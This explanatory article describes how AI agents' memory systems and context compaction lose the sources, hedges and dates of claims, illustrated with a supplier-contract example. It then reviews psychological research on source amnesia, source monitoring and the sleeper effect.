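# How AI agents forget the sources of what they remember: user claims and tool outputs that become plain facts

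## What does it mean for an AI agent to forget where a fact came from?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web search or a file editor. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for hours or weeks writes notes and reads them back later. Source amnesia means remembering a piece of information but forgetting where, when or from whom it came. Psychologists use the term for people who know a fact but can't say how they learned it. It also happens to agents in ordinary use, without anyone trying to deceive them, when software shortens a long history into a few lines.

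Suppose an office manager uses an agent to track supplier contracts. On 3 November the manager types, "I think the supplier contract renews in March, Priya mentioned it." The agent also needs the notice period, so it searches the web and finds an old forum post that gives 30 days. Before the session ends, the agent saves a note that reads, "Contract renews in March. Notice period is 30 days." In January the manager opens a new session and asks when the cancellation letter has to go out. The agent reads the note, which is its only record of the November session.

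Both sentences may be true, but an agent reading them in January cannot tell that one rests on a colleague's secondhand remark and the other on a stranger's post that may be about a different supplier. Both are testimony, meaning claims accepted because a person or text asserts them, and the agent never opened the contract.

### How an agent writes and reads its memory

The context window is the text that a language model can use to produce its next output. It is limited to a certain number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding the context window*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, states that everything counts towards this limit, including tool results. A long web page that the agent fetched an hour ago therefore takes up room that the next step may need.

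Software labels each message in the window by role. The user label marks what a person typed, the assistant label marks what the model wrote, and tool results have their own label. These labels are part of the attribution, which is whatever in a record identifies who or what a claim came from. During the November session, nobody has to write "the user said", because the manager's remark is already under the user label and the forum post is under the tool label. Much of the attribution is therefore in the labels rather than the sentences, so a rewrite that copies the sentences faithfully but omits the labels loses that attribution.

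Compaction is one such rewrite. It replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes an automatic version. When the input exceeds a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default, the model writes a summary. The software puts the summary in a special block and, on later requests, drops every message before that block. The default instruction begins "You have written a partial transcript for the initial task above" and tells the model to write down anything helpful, including the state of the work, next steps and "learnings". It doesn't tell the model to record who supplied each item. Its opening words also describe the whole transcript as the model's writing, although users and tools contributed to it.

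Developers can substitute their own instruction, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a setting that keeps the latest turns word for word and summarises only the older ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) documents a default summary prompt for Inspect, its framework for testing AI models. The prompt asks for the task overview, current state, important discoveries, next steps and "context to preserve". A summariser could include sources under that last item, but the prompt as described doesn't explicitly ask for them. OpenAI returns the compacted history as an encrypted item that people are not meant to read, so a developer cannot check whether "the user said" is still there.

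An agent keeps notes that must last between sessions in a memory store, such as a folder of text files or a searchable database. Many products fill the store by fact extraction, in which a language model turns conversation into short standalone statements. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) compares two such products, mem0 and LangMem, with a verbatim store, which keeps the original turns unchanged and retrieves them by their similarity to the current question. Extraction loses sources largely because each statement has to make sense without the conversation around it, and the easiest way to achieve that is to remove references to the conversation, including any mention of the speaker.

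Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, give one notation that covers all these designs. Leaving out the time indices, let M be the memory, φ the new material from the latest step (tool outputs, reasoning, feedback), Q the task, and o what the agent currently observes, including whatever part of the history is still visible to it. The cycle then runs as follows:

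- Formation, M′ = F(M, φ), picks out of the new material what may be useful later. Most systems do not store the history whole.
- Evolution, M″ = E(M′), merges duplicate entries, settles conflicts and discards what seems to have little value.
- Retrieval, m = R(M″, o, Q), fetches the entries that bear on the present task.
- The model then chooses an action, a = π(o, m, Q), where π stands for its way of turning inputs into actions.

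Suppose instead that in November the manager had typed "I have the contract in front of me and it renews in March", and the search had returned the supplier's own current terms. If formation produces the same two sentences in both cases, then the memory and the retrieved text are the same, and π receives the same inputs in January. However careful the model is then, it cannot tell from the note whether the evidence was good or poor. The agent could still check elsewhere, since o depends on the state of the world and the contract may be in a shared folder, but nothing in the note indicates that it needs to.

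Evolution can also remove a source that formation had kept. If the manager asks in December, "it was March, wasn't it?", a system that merges duplicates may combine the question with the existing entry. The record then no longer shows whether two people gave the date or one person repeated it.

The January session starts empty. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, says that each session begins with a "fresh context window". The software then loads notes that the model wrote earlier from the user's corrections and preferences, which Anthropic calls "Claude's notes to itself from previous sessions". Anthropic's more general *Memory tool* gives the model a folder of files that it can create, edit and delete. The software automatically adds an instruction to view "your memory directory" before doing anything else, and to assume that the context may be lost at any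 moment.

The model wrote the note in its own words, the surrounding instruction calls it the model's memory, and the messages labeled as coming from others are no longer in the context window. This makes the note first-person memory, meaning text that an agent reads as its own record of what it knows and has done. The term describes how the model receives the text and doesn't imply that the model has experiences or beliefs.

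The note does arrive with a label, because the memory tool returns a file's contents to the model as a tool result. But that label identifies only the file the software just opened, not earlier sources such as the manager, Priya and the forum. Anthropic's recommended format shows a file with its path and line numbers, and a folder with the sizes of its files. Neither includes an author or a date, although developers may add them. Sometimes the content itself indicates whose it is. In Anthropic's worked example, the model reads a stored file of customer-service rules and tells the user that it is working from "your customer service guidelines", but a bare sentence about a notice period doesn't indicate an owner.

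### Speaker, hedge, date and pointer

The contract note is missing the speaker, the hedge, the date and a provenance pointer. The speaker is whoever made the claim. Here that is the manager, whose source was Priya, and, for the notice period, an unknown person on a forum. The hedge is the wording that marks a claim as uncertain, here "I think". The date is when someone made the claim or when it was true. A provenance pointer is a link from a stored statement to the original turn, document or tool result it came from, and the agent never wrote one.

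Removing "the user said" when turning a history into memory is attribution loss, which is a different fault from losing the hedge. The two often happen together, so they are easy to confuse. Kwon separates them by wording a single claim in several ways, including one with a speaker but no hedge ("A user states" that Alice's clearance is admin) and one with only a hedge ("Alice is probably an admin"). The lines below do the same for all four items. The first is a full note about the renewal, and each later line drops one item and keeps the other three.

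| Lost | The note then reads |
|---|---|
| Nothing | On 3 November the user thought, from something Priya mentioned, that the contract renews in March (log 17, message 4). |
| Speaker | As of 3 November, the contract probably renews in March (log 17, message 4). |
| Hedge | On 3 November the user reported, from Priya, that the contract renews in March (log 17, message 4). |
| Date | The user thinks, from something Priya mentioned, that the contract renews in March (log 17, message 4). |
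| Pointer | On 3 November the user thought, from something Priya mentioned, that the contract renews in March. |

If an agent forgets who made a claim, it doesn't know whom to ask about it. It also loses one basis for deciding how much weight to give the claim, since Priya may run the purchasing department or may have overheard something in a corridor.

The hedge matters for calibration, which is how well one's confidence in claims matches how often such claims are true. The manager said "I think", and the agent deleted it. The forum post about the notice period may have contained no hedge, because people on forums often sound certain, and the doubt came from the kind of source it was. To keep that doubt, the agent would have had to add words of its own, such as "from a forum post, not checked". An instruction to preserve the speaker's wording would keep the manager's "I think" but would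 not add a warning about the notice period.

A single note can involve several dates. The forum author wrote the post at one time, the agent read it at another, and the software saved the note a little later. A timestamp that the software adds automatically records only when the note was saved, so a post from years ago can look new. "March" is also ambiguous without a year, because an agent that reads the note the following April can't tell which March the manager meant. Kwon describes the general pattern, in which a remark was once true, the correction came in a session the agent never saw, and nothing in the stored fact shows how old it is.

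A date alone does not settle whether a claim still holds. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) argues that every record in an agent's memory can be accurate while the grounds for its saved conclusions change somewhere the agent can't see. If the supplier issues new terms in December, a correctly dated note from November won't show the change. An agent that had also recorded what the 30 days was based on would at least know which document to check again.

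The provenance pointer differs from the other three items because the agent can use it to recover them. If the pointer is intact and the November log is still on disk, the agent can reopen message 4 and find the speaker, the hedge and the date. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a working system called WikiTrace, in which each lesson in the agent's memory carries the identifier of the past run it came from. The agent has access to the records of those runs as read-only files. Its instructions are to read the source run when a lesson lacks the detail needed to act on it, comes from a run that failed, or conflicts with another lesson. This works only if someone keeps the records. If the office deletes its logs after sixty days, the agent can no longer open "log 17, message 4" by January, and the full note in the table is still usable only because it has the other three items in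 words.

A pointer to a source also doesn't make a claim better supported. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents can record where their information comes from, distinguishes the history of a piece of text from the support for it, since a statement can come from a document that gives no good reason to believe it. A pointer from "Notice period is 30 days" to the forum post would still be useful, because it would show that the source is weak. The survey recommends storing each new memory with its type of source, the time, the supporting evidence and a level of confidence, along with which agent wrote it, what kind of rewriting produced it, and how it has changed since. It also recommends keeping raw observations apart from extracted facts and from the agent's inferences. "Contract renews in March" could be any of these, and its wording doesn't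 show which.

### Invented facts and forgotten ones

Source amnesia differs from invention, though the two are easy to confuse. Invention is what people usually mean when they say a language model hallucinates. Comparing the note with the transcript shows whether the agent invented anything. Here, someone did say March and a page did give 30 days, so the agent made up neither. If the note had read "Contract renews on 14 March", the day would be invented. If it had read "According to the contract, notice is 30 days", the figure would be genuine but the source invented. That is arguably worse than a missing source, because the false attribution would discourage anyone from checking. Whether the claim is true is a separate question, which requires comparing the note with the contract. If the contract does renew in March, the note is correct but still lacks its source.

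Forgetting is the opposite failure, where the information itself is missing. If the agent had saved nothing about the renewal, it would have had to ask the manager or find the contract in January, and either would probably have given a better answer than the note did.

Stored information can also fail to reach the context window when the agent needs it. *Keep It InMind* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, includes a system that recalls a user's tree-nut allergy on request but then recommends macarons, which are made with almonds, because the allergy entry wasn't in its context at that moment. In the contract example, the agent retrieves the right note at the right time, but the note contains only two plain statements with no sources.

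## How do people keep a fact and lose its source?

In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described source amnesia in a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder associated with alcoholism. A few minutes after he read her a story, she could answer questions about some of its details. But she denied that anyone had read her a story, and thought the details had come into her mind by chance. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984) begin *Retrieval without Recollection* with this case and then test the same effect in an experiment.

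The term "source amnesia" comes from a 1966 hypnosis study by Evans and Thorn, described in *The Relation Between Source Memory and Aging* (Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues, 1991). An experimenter read three obscure facts to hypnotized people. Afterwards, some of them could recall one or more of the facts but not that the experimenter was the source. In a typical study of this kind, the hypnotist also suggests that people will forget the session. Those who later remember the facts often give a plausible but false explanation of how they know them, such as having read them somewhere.

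Hypnosis is a poor model of ordinary forgetting because hypnotized people usually forget after someone suggests that they will. They can remember the session when the hypnotist gives a prearranged cue, so the memory of the source still existed. Some theorists argue that the subjects remember all along and withhold the answer. The International Society of Hypnosis' *Posthypnotic amnesia* compares the condition with other failures to retrieve a memory. An agent whose only record is a two-line note can't use a cue to recover what the note left out, because that information was never saved.

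### Amnesic patients and invented facts

In 1981 Schacter, Tulving and Wang taught a young man with a severe memory disorder after a head injury little-known facts, such as that Theodore Roosevelt held the world record for shaking hands. Twenty minutes later the man knew more than half of the answers, but he remembered the source of only 11% of those. He usually said he had guessed or had read the answer in a newspaper or magazine. Since only one person had taught him the facts, the study couldn't show whether he would also confuse one teacher with another.

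In the 1984 experiments, two experimenters sat at opposite ends of a table, facing a patient. One asked a question such as "What job did Bob Hope's father have?" and, if the patient couldn't answer, gave the answer "fireman". The experimenters had made this up, so the patient couldn't have learned it anywhere else. They repeated the question after one or four others, seconds or minutes later. If the patient now gave that answer, they asked how he or she knew it. They also mixed in easy questions about well-known people, so that "school" or "television" would sometimes be a sensible source to name.

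Patients who recalled a fact could still name the wrong experimenter as its source, or fail to remember that either experimenter had told them. Both mistakes count as source amnesia in the broad sense, but Schacter and colleagues use that term only for the second and call the first "source forgetting".

The eight patients had conditions that included early Alzheimer's disease, encephalitis and head injury. They recalled fewer facts than healthy people would, and perhaps anyone who remembered a fact so weakly would also lose its source. To test this, the team ran a second experiment in which 24 students heard 54 invented facts. Half took the test after 20 minutes and half after a week, by which time their recall had fallen to the patients' level.

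| | Patients, after seconds or minutes | Students, after 20 minutes | Students, after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts recalled | 30% | 55% | 31% |
| Recalled, and named the right experimenter | 37% | 85% | 58% |
| Recalled, but named the wrong experimenter | 24% | 12% | 36% |
| Recalled, but credited neither experimenter | 39% | 3% | 6% |

The last three rows are shares of the recalled facts. The patients recalled about the same proportion of facts as the students tested after a week, but were more than six times as likely to credit a recalled fact to neither experimenter. Generally weak memory can't easily explain that difference.

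Patients sometimes credited neither experimenter with a fact they had been told minutes earlier. In 70% of these errors, they said they had guessed the answer or worked it out from what they knew about the person. In the other 30%, they made up an outside source, as when one woman said she had learned from a newspaper article that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats.

These results are weak evidence of how often healthy people forget their sources. After a week, the students confused the two experimenters three times as often, but the small rise in answers that credited neither was not statistically significant. Among the patients, the rate of this second error ranged from 6% to 100% of recalled facts. Patients who did badly on two tests sensitive to frontal lobe damage tended to make the error more often (a correlation of 0.74), but there were only eight patients, and the team looked for this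 pattern only after seeing the variation. The researchers then tested four more patients who had signs of frontal damage but no severe memory disorder, and none made the error on a fact they recalled. So the first eight patients' errors may depend on a combination of impairments that healthy people don't have.

The procedure also made it easier for the students to remember sources. The experimenters told them in advance to remember who said what, and both experimenters were in the room during the test. Someone who tries to remember the source of a fact months later, in a different building, gets no such reminder. Schacter and colleagues accept that healthy people might forget the whole learning episode after months or years, and point out that hardly anyone remembers who first told them that George Washington was the first president of the United States.

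### Healthy and older adults

Healthy people can remember something very well and still have almost no memory of where they came across it. Brown, Deffenbacher and Sturgill (1977) showed students photographs of faces, some in one room and the rest in another. Two days later, the students picked out the familiar face 96% of the time but named the right room only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

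Experimenters can also change memory for the source without changing memory for the content. Rothkopf, Fisher and Billington (1982) had three people make statements on video. Some viewers watched all three on one monitor, and others watched each on a separate monitor. Both groups recalled the statements equally well, but those with three monitors were much better at remembering who had made them. Geiselman and Crawley (1983) got a similar result by telling listeners about the speakers' personal histories. This helped them remember who had read a sentence but did not affect how well they recognised the sentence.

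Older adults have more trouble remembering sources than young adults do, but they often remember fewer facts as well, so the trouble with sources could reflect weaker memory in general. To address this, the 1991 study gave some older adults extra exposure to the material until they recalled as many facts as the young adults. In the main experiment, 40 older adults with an average age of 69 and 40 young adults with an average age of 19 watched a video in which a man and a woman read out 40 invented facts. The readers either alternated at random or each read a long block of facts in turn.

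When the two age groups recalled equal numbers of facts, the older adults were worse at naming the reader in the block version but not in the random version. Perhaps the younger adults were better at using the blocks to work out who had been speaking. The result doesn't support a general rule that ageing damages memory for sources more than memory for facts.

The 1991 paper also mentions two everyday consequences that other researchers have linked to poor source memory in older people. One is telling the same person a story twice. The other is mistaking an unknown name for a famous one when it is familiar only from an earlier list.

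People can therefore remember a fact and forget its source, but the two kinds of memory are not fully independent. In the 1984 experiment, students remembered both facts and sources better when they knew a lot about the person described. After 20 minutes, they recalled 73% of the facts about these people and 36% of the facts about made-up people. They named the right experimenter for 91% of the facts they recalled about the people they knew, compared with 74% for the made-up people. Memory for both facts and sources was worse after the one-week delay.

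*Explaining Recollection without Remembering* (Chen, Gomes and Brainerd, 2018) discusses findings in which people get details of an item's presentation right although they fail to remember the item. These findings contradict researchers' traditional assumption that nobody can remember the source of an item without remembering the item itself. One explanation, the dual-recollection model, is that people can recollect an item and its context separately, and that the two kinds of recollection affect tests of items and tests of sources differently. If that is right, a person can lose either the item or its context and keep the other.

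### Working out where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the source monitoring framework, the leading account of how people identify the sources of their memories. Its central claim is that people infer a memory's source when they recall it, from the kind of detail it contains, because the memory usually has no label recording where it came from.

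Suppose the office manager remembers in December that the supplier contract renews in March, and wonders how she knows. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Some traces of the original event come to mind along with the fact. They may include perceptual detail (the sound of a voice), context (a corridor, a Monday), feeling (irritation at the interruption) and traces of mental effort (having counted twelve months forward from a start date).
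2. She compares these traces with what she would expect from each possible source. A voice and a corridor suggest that somebody told her. A memory of counting months suggests that she worked it out.
3. She usually settles the matter quickly, without noticing that she has made a judgement.
4. If the traces are unclear and the answer matters, she can reason more slowly. She may recall that Priya was on leave that week, or that she has never opened the contract file.

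This process can go wrong at several points. If she was distracted when Priya spoke, she may have stored the date with little surrounding detail. If two colleagues told her similar things in the same corridor, remembering the corridor won't help her tell them apart. And if she is in a hurry, she may accept the first answer that seems right. When people lack useful details, they rely on weaker clues, especially how familiar the information is or how easily it comes to mind. This would explain the mistakes about famous names, where a person finds a name familiar but has forgotten the list it appeared on, and so concludes that its owner is famous. Forgetting a source can also affect how persuasive a doubtful claim is. Psychologists study this as the sleeper effect.

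The framework also explains why separate monitors helped people remember who was speaking. They gave each speaker a distinct location, which viewers could later use as evidence of who said what, but added nothing to the content of the statements.

An agent that reads the bare note "Contract renews in March" can only try something like the fourth step, by asking which source would plausibly have supplied that claim. It can't check its answer against a memory of a voice or a corridor.

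Johnson and Raye (1981) had earlier studied how people tell what they perceived from what they only thought or imagined, a version of the problem they called reality monitoring. An example is remembering whether you sent an email or only planned to. In their account, memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail and more about time and place, while memories of thoughts tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. Researchers have since given similar tests to language models.

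If the account is right, people should find it easier to tell their own thoughts from outside events than to tell two similar outside sources apart. Results from older adults fit this reasonably well. In a 1989 experiment by Hashtroudi, Johnson and Chrosniak, older people were as good as the young at telling what they had imagined from what they had perceived, but worse in the other conditions. The advantage isn't reliable, though, since Rabinowitz found in the same year that older people were worse than the young at judging whether they had read a word or produced it themselves.

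People also tend to remember material better when they produce it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. But producing material can make its source harder to identify if other people's contributions are very similar. Landau and Marsh found this with participants who alternated between solving word puzzles and copying sentences from an experimenter, and who later misattributed a large share of the material.

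### Remembering what an AI wrote

Writing with a chatbot produces the same kind of mixture, because the person and the program contribute similar text to a single document. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could tell the two contributions apart a week later. Their 184 participants, in Britain and the United States, came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They worked alone on half of the problems and used a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for the other half. They then wrote one sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot.

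The software prevented people working alone from opening the chatbot or pasting text. People working with the chatbot had to paste its text into the form and could edit it only by deleting.

About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen, and said which ones they remembered working on. For each of those, they said whether the idea, and separately the sentence, had come from them or from working with the AI, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Most did not expect the test, since fewer than 10% had guessed that the study was about remembering their earlier work.

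Participants recognised 87% of their own sentences but also claimed to remember about a quarter of the unseen ones. How well they remembered sources depended heavily on who had done what. The table gives the rates the researchers estimated with a statistical model and the average confidence about the idea.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea |
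|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

When the AI had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, participants correctly identified the source of the idea only 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. They usually claimed the AI's idea as their own. A possible explanation, from the source monitoring framework, is that writing a sentence about an idea leaves traces of the writer's own mental effort, and a week later the writer may take those traces as evidence of having thought of the idea too.

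A simpler explanation could account for part of the result. The test showed participants the sentence but not the original idea, so someone who recognised the sentence as their own might have assumed that the idea was theirs too. Giving the same answer to both questions would produce good scores when the two sources matched and poor scores when they didn't, which is roughly the pattern in the table. The study also had no condition in which people worked with another person, so it can't show whether an AI causes more confusion than a human partner would.

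Correct answers can also come from luck, so Zindulka and colleagues used a second model to separate memory from guessing. Let s be the probability that someone who recognises an item also remembers its source, and β the probability that someone who doesn't remember the source guesses "AI". The probability of a correct answer is then s + (1 − s)β for an AI's idea and s + (1 − s)(1 − β) for one's own. For ideas, the team estimated s at 0.39 and β at 0.43. These estimates give 65% correct for the AI's ideas and 74% for one's own. On these estimates, about 40% of the correct answers about the AI's ideas were guesses.

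For sentences, s was higher (0.62), and people who had forgotten the source tended to guess that it was the AI (β = 0.60). Participants could see the sentences, and 58% mentioned using features of the writing, such as tone or grammar, to decide who had written a text. The model did not account for variation between individual items, so the researchers treat its figures as averages.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. When they had developed an AI's idea themselves, their average confidence was 80 out of 100, and they were slightly more confident when wrong than when right (the correlation between confidence and accuracy was −0.09). When the same source had produced both the idea and the sentence, confidence rose with accuracy, but only modestly (correlations of about 0.23). At the end, participants also overestimated their overall performance, by 12% for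 ideas and 6% for sentences. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that rules requiring people to disclose their use of AI can't rely on memory, and recommend that writing software record who contributed what.

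## Why can a doubtful claim gain force once its source is forgotten?

People usually give a claim less weight when they distrust its source. If they later remember the claim but not the source, they may lose their reason for doubting it and believe it more than they did at first. Psychologists call this delayed increase in belief the sleeper effect. A discounting cue is the information that caused the doubt, such as a source's poor reputation or a note saying an article is wrong.

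Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield named the sleeper effect in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), which reports their research on films the US Army showed to soldiers during the Second World War. They measured opinions either five days or nine weeks after a film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks, although the effects of persuasion normally fade. One of their four explanations was that soldiers at first suspected the film was propaganda, but that a source "is more quickly forgotten than the material presented".

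Their study couldn't test this explanation, because every film came from the same source. The delayed rise also appeared on only some of the opinion questions. Gillig and Greenwald later pointed out in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (1974) that the 1949 book gave no rule for predicting which questions would show it.

### The same article from two sources

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students short articles on four current controversies, each ending with the name of its author or publication. Students read the same text but were given different sources. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students read that it came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, and others read that it came from the Soviet newspaper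 *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

The students gave their opinions five days before reading the articles, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions, each of whom read four articles. In the table, net change is the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position minus the percentage in which a student moved away. The last row is the sum of the first two.

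| Net change of opinion | Trustworthy source | Untrustworthy source |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after reading | +23.0 | +6.6 |
| Over the next four weeks | −10.7 | +7.4 |
| Total after four weeks | +12.3 | +14.0 |

The source had a large effect on whether students accepted an article at first, but almost none a month later. It had no detectable effect on what they learned. Students answered 84% of factual questions correctly for trustworthy sources and 82% for untrustworthy ones, and four weeks later the figures were 65% and 67%. Hovland and Weiss concluded that students had understood the articles from untrustworthy sources equally well but had at first refused to accept them.

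Most students could still name the sources, however. Among those who had initially disagreed with an untrustworthy source, 93% could name it immediately and 55% could four weeks later. Although 55% was the lowest figure of any group, it is hard to explain if opinions rose simply because people forgot the source. Hovland and Weiss therefore suggested that people may remember the source when asked but no longer think of it when they consider the topic.

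A follow-up experiment by Kelman and Hovland in 1953 supported this idea. When the experimenters reminded people of the source just before the delayed test, its credibility affected their opinions again.

### A rise or a slower fall

Over four weeks, the influence of the trustworthy source changed by −10.7 and that of the untrustworthy source by +7.4. Hovland and Weiss's statistically significant result was the difference between these two changes. Such a difference can arise mainly because the trustworthy source loses influence. Gillig and Greenwald found that no study after 1949 had shown a statistically significant rise for the untrustworthy source alone.

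Researchers now distinguish an absolute sleeper effect from a relative one. In an absolute effect, agreement with the doubtful message rises over time, and by more than it does among people who never received the message. In a relative effect, agreement merely falls less than it does when the same message comes from a credible source. The invented scores below show the difference on a scale from 0 to 10. Each cell gives agreement immediately and some weeks later.

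| Pattern | Doubtful source | Credible source | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute sleeper effect | 4, then 5 | 7, then 6 | 4, then 4 |
| Relative, with no rise | 4, then 4 | 7, then 6 | 4, then 4 |
| Relative, with everyone drifting up | 4, then 5 | 7, then 6 | 4, then 5 |
| Fading boomerang | 3, then 4 | 7, then 6 | 4, then 4 |

In the last row, the message at first pushes people away from its position, and they later drift back to the view they would have held without it. This looks like a sleeper effect only if the study lacks a control group that received no message.

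Gillig and Greenwald looked for an absolute effect in seven experiments with 656 people. Their messages argued against the widespread use of penicillin, against yearly medical check-ups and for massive doses of vitamin C. In the early experiments, the doubtful source was a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine. In the later ones, they instead warned that the content was not necessarily factual. They measured opinions soon after the message and again about two weeks later.

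Agreement with the doubtful messages barely changed. The combined experiments had a 95% chance of detecting a true rise of half a point on the 15-point scale, so a large effect was unlikely to go undetected. Agreement with the credible source fell over time only among people who had not first read arguments against the message. Gillig and Greenwald concluded that this fall could account for the earlier results without any sleeper effect.

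### When the warning comes last

In 1978 Gruder and colleagues argued that most studies had not tested the sleeper effect fairly. They said a fair test needed a message that was persuasive on its own and a discounting cue that completely cancelled its influence at first. People then had to stop connecting the two while the message still had some force. When they met these conditions, they found an absolute sleeper effect. They had also put the cue after the message, while most earlier studies had put it before.

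*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports sixteen computer-based experiments that tested whether it mattered if the discrediting cue came before or after the message. In a single session, people read many short messages about consumer products or public policy and gave their opinions after varying numbers of other screens. Only five of 26 tests for a sleeper effect were statistically significant, and in four of those the cue came after the message. The average effect was about 0.07 standard deviations when the cue came last, and close to zero when it came before or alongside the message.

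A seventeenth experiment repeated the procedure of Gruder's team over six weeks. Students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week and underlined its main points. An editor's note said new research had shown that the article's conclusion was false. When the note came after the article, agreement started near that of students who had not read the article, then rose significantly. Agreement did not rise when the note came first. At the end, only 8.4% of the students could correctly recall what the note said.

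Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that the effect appears reliably when people

- pick out the important arguments in the message,
- receive the discounting cue after the message, and
- rate the source's trustworthiness before giving their first opinion.

These conditions are quite specific. They usually don't hold for a rumour heard in a corridor, where the listener knows who is speaking before hearing it and doesn't underline the main points.

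### Dissociation or faster decay

Hovland and Weiss's explanation became known as the dissociation hypothesis. It holds that people store the message and the discounting cue together, but the connection between them weakens with time, so the topic later brings to mind the message but not the cue. Pratkanis and colleagues read the hypothesis as predicting a sleeper effect whether the cue comes before or after the message, because the connection should weaken in both cases.

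They preferred an explanation called differential decay, which treats the message and the cue as two opposing attempts at persuasion, each with its own influence that fades over time. A sleeper effect occurs when the two start about equally strong but the cue's influence fades faster. Earlier research on opposing messages had suggested that what people read first keeps its influence longer, so the cue should fade faster when it comes last.

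Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message raises agreement by 10 points and loses half its influence every eight weeks, while a warning after it lowers agreement by 10 points and loses half its influence every two weeks. If t is the number of weeks since reading, the net change in opinion is

10 × 2^(−t/8) − 10 × 2^(−t/2).

This gives a net change of 0 at the start, +3.4 after two weeks, +4.6 after four, +4.4 after eight and +2.5 after sixteen. Agreement rises only because the warning fades faster than the message, and it falls again once little of the warning is left to fade. In one of the computer experiments, agreement also rose at short delays and then declined. If the warning had come first and faded as slowly as the message, the net change would have stayed at zero.

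The effect of presentation order favours differential decay but doesn't rule out dissociation. People who are warned first may read the article more critically, which leaves the message with less influence to recover later. Pratkanis and colleagues accept that a modified dissociation hypothesis could fit their results. The two explanations are also hard to separate because it is difficult to tell whether people have lost a memory or merely fail to retrieve it.

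Neither process is necessary when software saves an agent's claim and deletes the warning. Experiments on agents are needed to show what the agent then does with the claim.

### How large is the effect?

In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. They expressed each change over time as d, the change in average agreement divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary.

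Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21, while agreement with messages that came with a discounting cue rose by 0.08. Agreement also rose by 0.08 among people who had received no message. On average, the studies showed a relative sleeper effect but no absolute one.

The average included studies with very different procedures. Kumkale and Albarracín expected the effect to be stronger when the cue came last and when people were able to think about the message and had a reason to. They measured this roughly, by whether people went through the message more than once, whether its topic affected them, and how much they already knew about it. The table gives the average change in agreement for messages with a discounting cue.

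| | Cue before message | Cue after message |
|---|---|---|
| Message presented once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Message repeated | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Topic of little consequence to readers | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Topic with consequences for readers | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Low or moderate prior knowledge | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| High prior knowledge | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Only the three figures near 0.25 are clear increases, and they are significantly larger than the change among people who received no message. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.25 moves the average person from the middle of the original group to above about 60% of it. This effect is small, but about as large as the decline for credible sources.

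This memory error depends on careful reading because a person who has thought about an argument is more likely to remember it, and the argument can regain influence only if it persuaded them in the first place. In line with this, the sleeper effect was larger when the cue had cancelled more of the message's initial influence. It was also larger when fewer people remembered the cue, although only 11 data sets provided that information.

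The figure of 0.25 depends heavily on a single article against the four-day week. Of the ten data sets in which the cue came last and the topic had consequences for readers, eight used a version of it. Another article by Gruder's team, about a traffic rule, produced no rise. Many of the studies were also small, with a median of 27 people receiving the discounting cue. Kumkale and Albarracín found no sign that journals had published only the successful experiments.

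Agreement later rose by 0.22 when the cue was a statement that the message was wrong, but by an average of only 0.02 when the cue was just a source that people distrusted. Part of this gap may come from timing, because the statements always followed the message. But even when the distrusted source was given after the message, the rise was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.21, so there may have been no rise. Support is therefore weak for the familiar version of the effect, in which people forget a disreputable speaker and come to believe what the speaker said. The evidence is much better that credible and doubtful sources become more alike in influence over time, mainly because the credible ones lose theirs.

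A later study, *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017), reports a sleeper effect in which agreement with a trusted person's poor argument can rise over time. The paper attributes this to people who paid more attention to the speaker than to the argument, and who later forget that the argument was weak but are still influenced by the speaker. A claim can thus gain force when people forget a reason to doubt it, even one unrelated to its source.

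### Familiar claims and forgotten labels

Most sleeper-effect experiments use messages with arguments that people can remember. Many everyday claims, such as a renewal date or the running speed of a mouse, come without arguments. People still tend to judge such claims truer when they have encountered them before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992), in *Dissociation of Processes in Belief*, separated this effect of familiarity from memory for the source. They presented statements with their sources and told participants which sources were truthful. Participants later rated statements from untruthful sources as truer than new statements, unless the sources were especially memorable.

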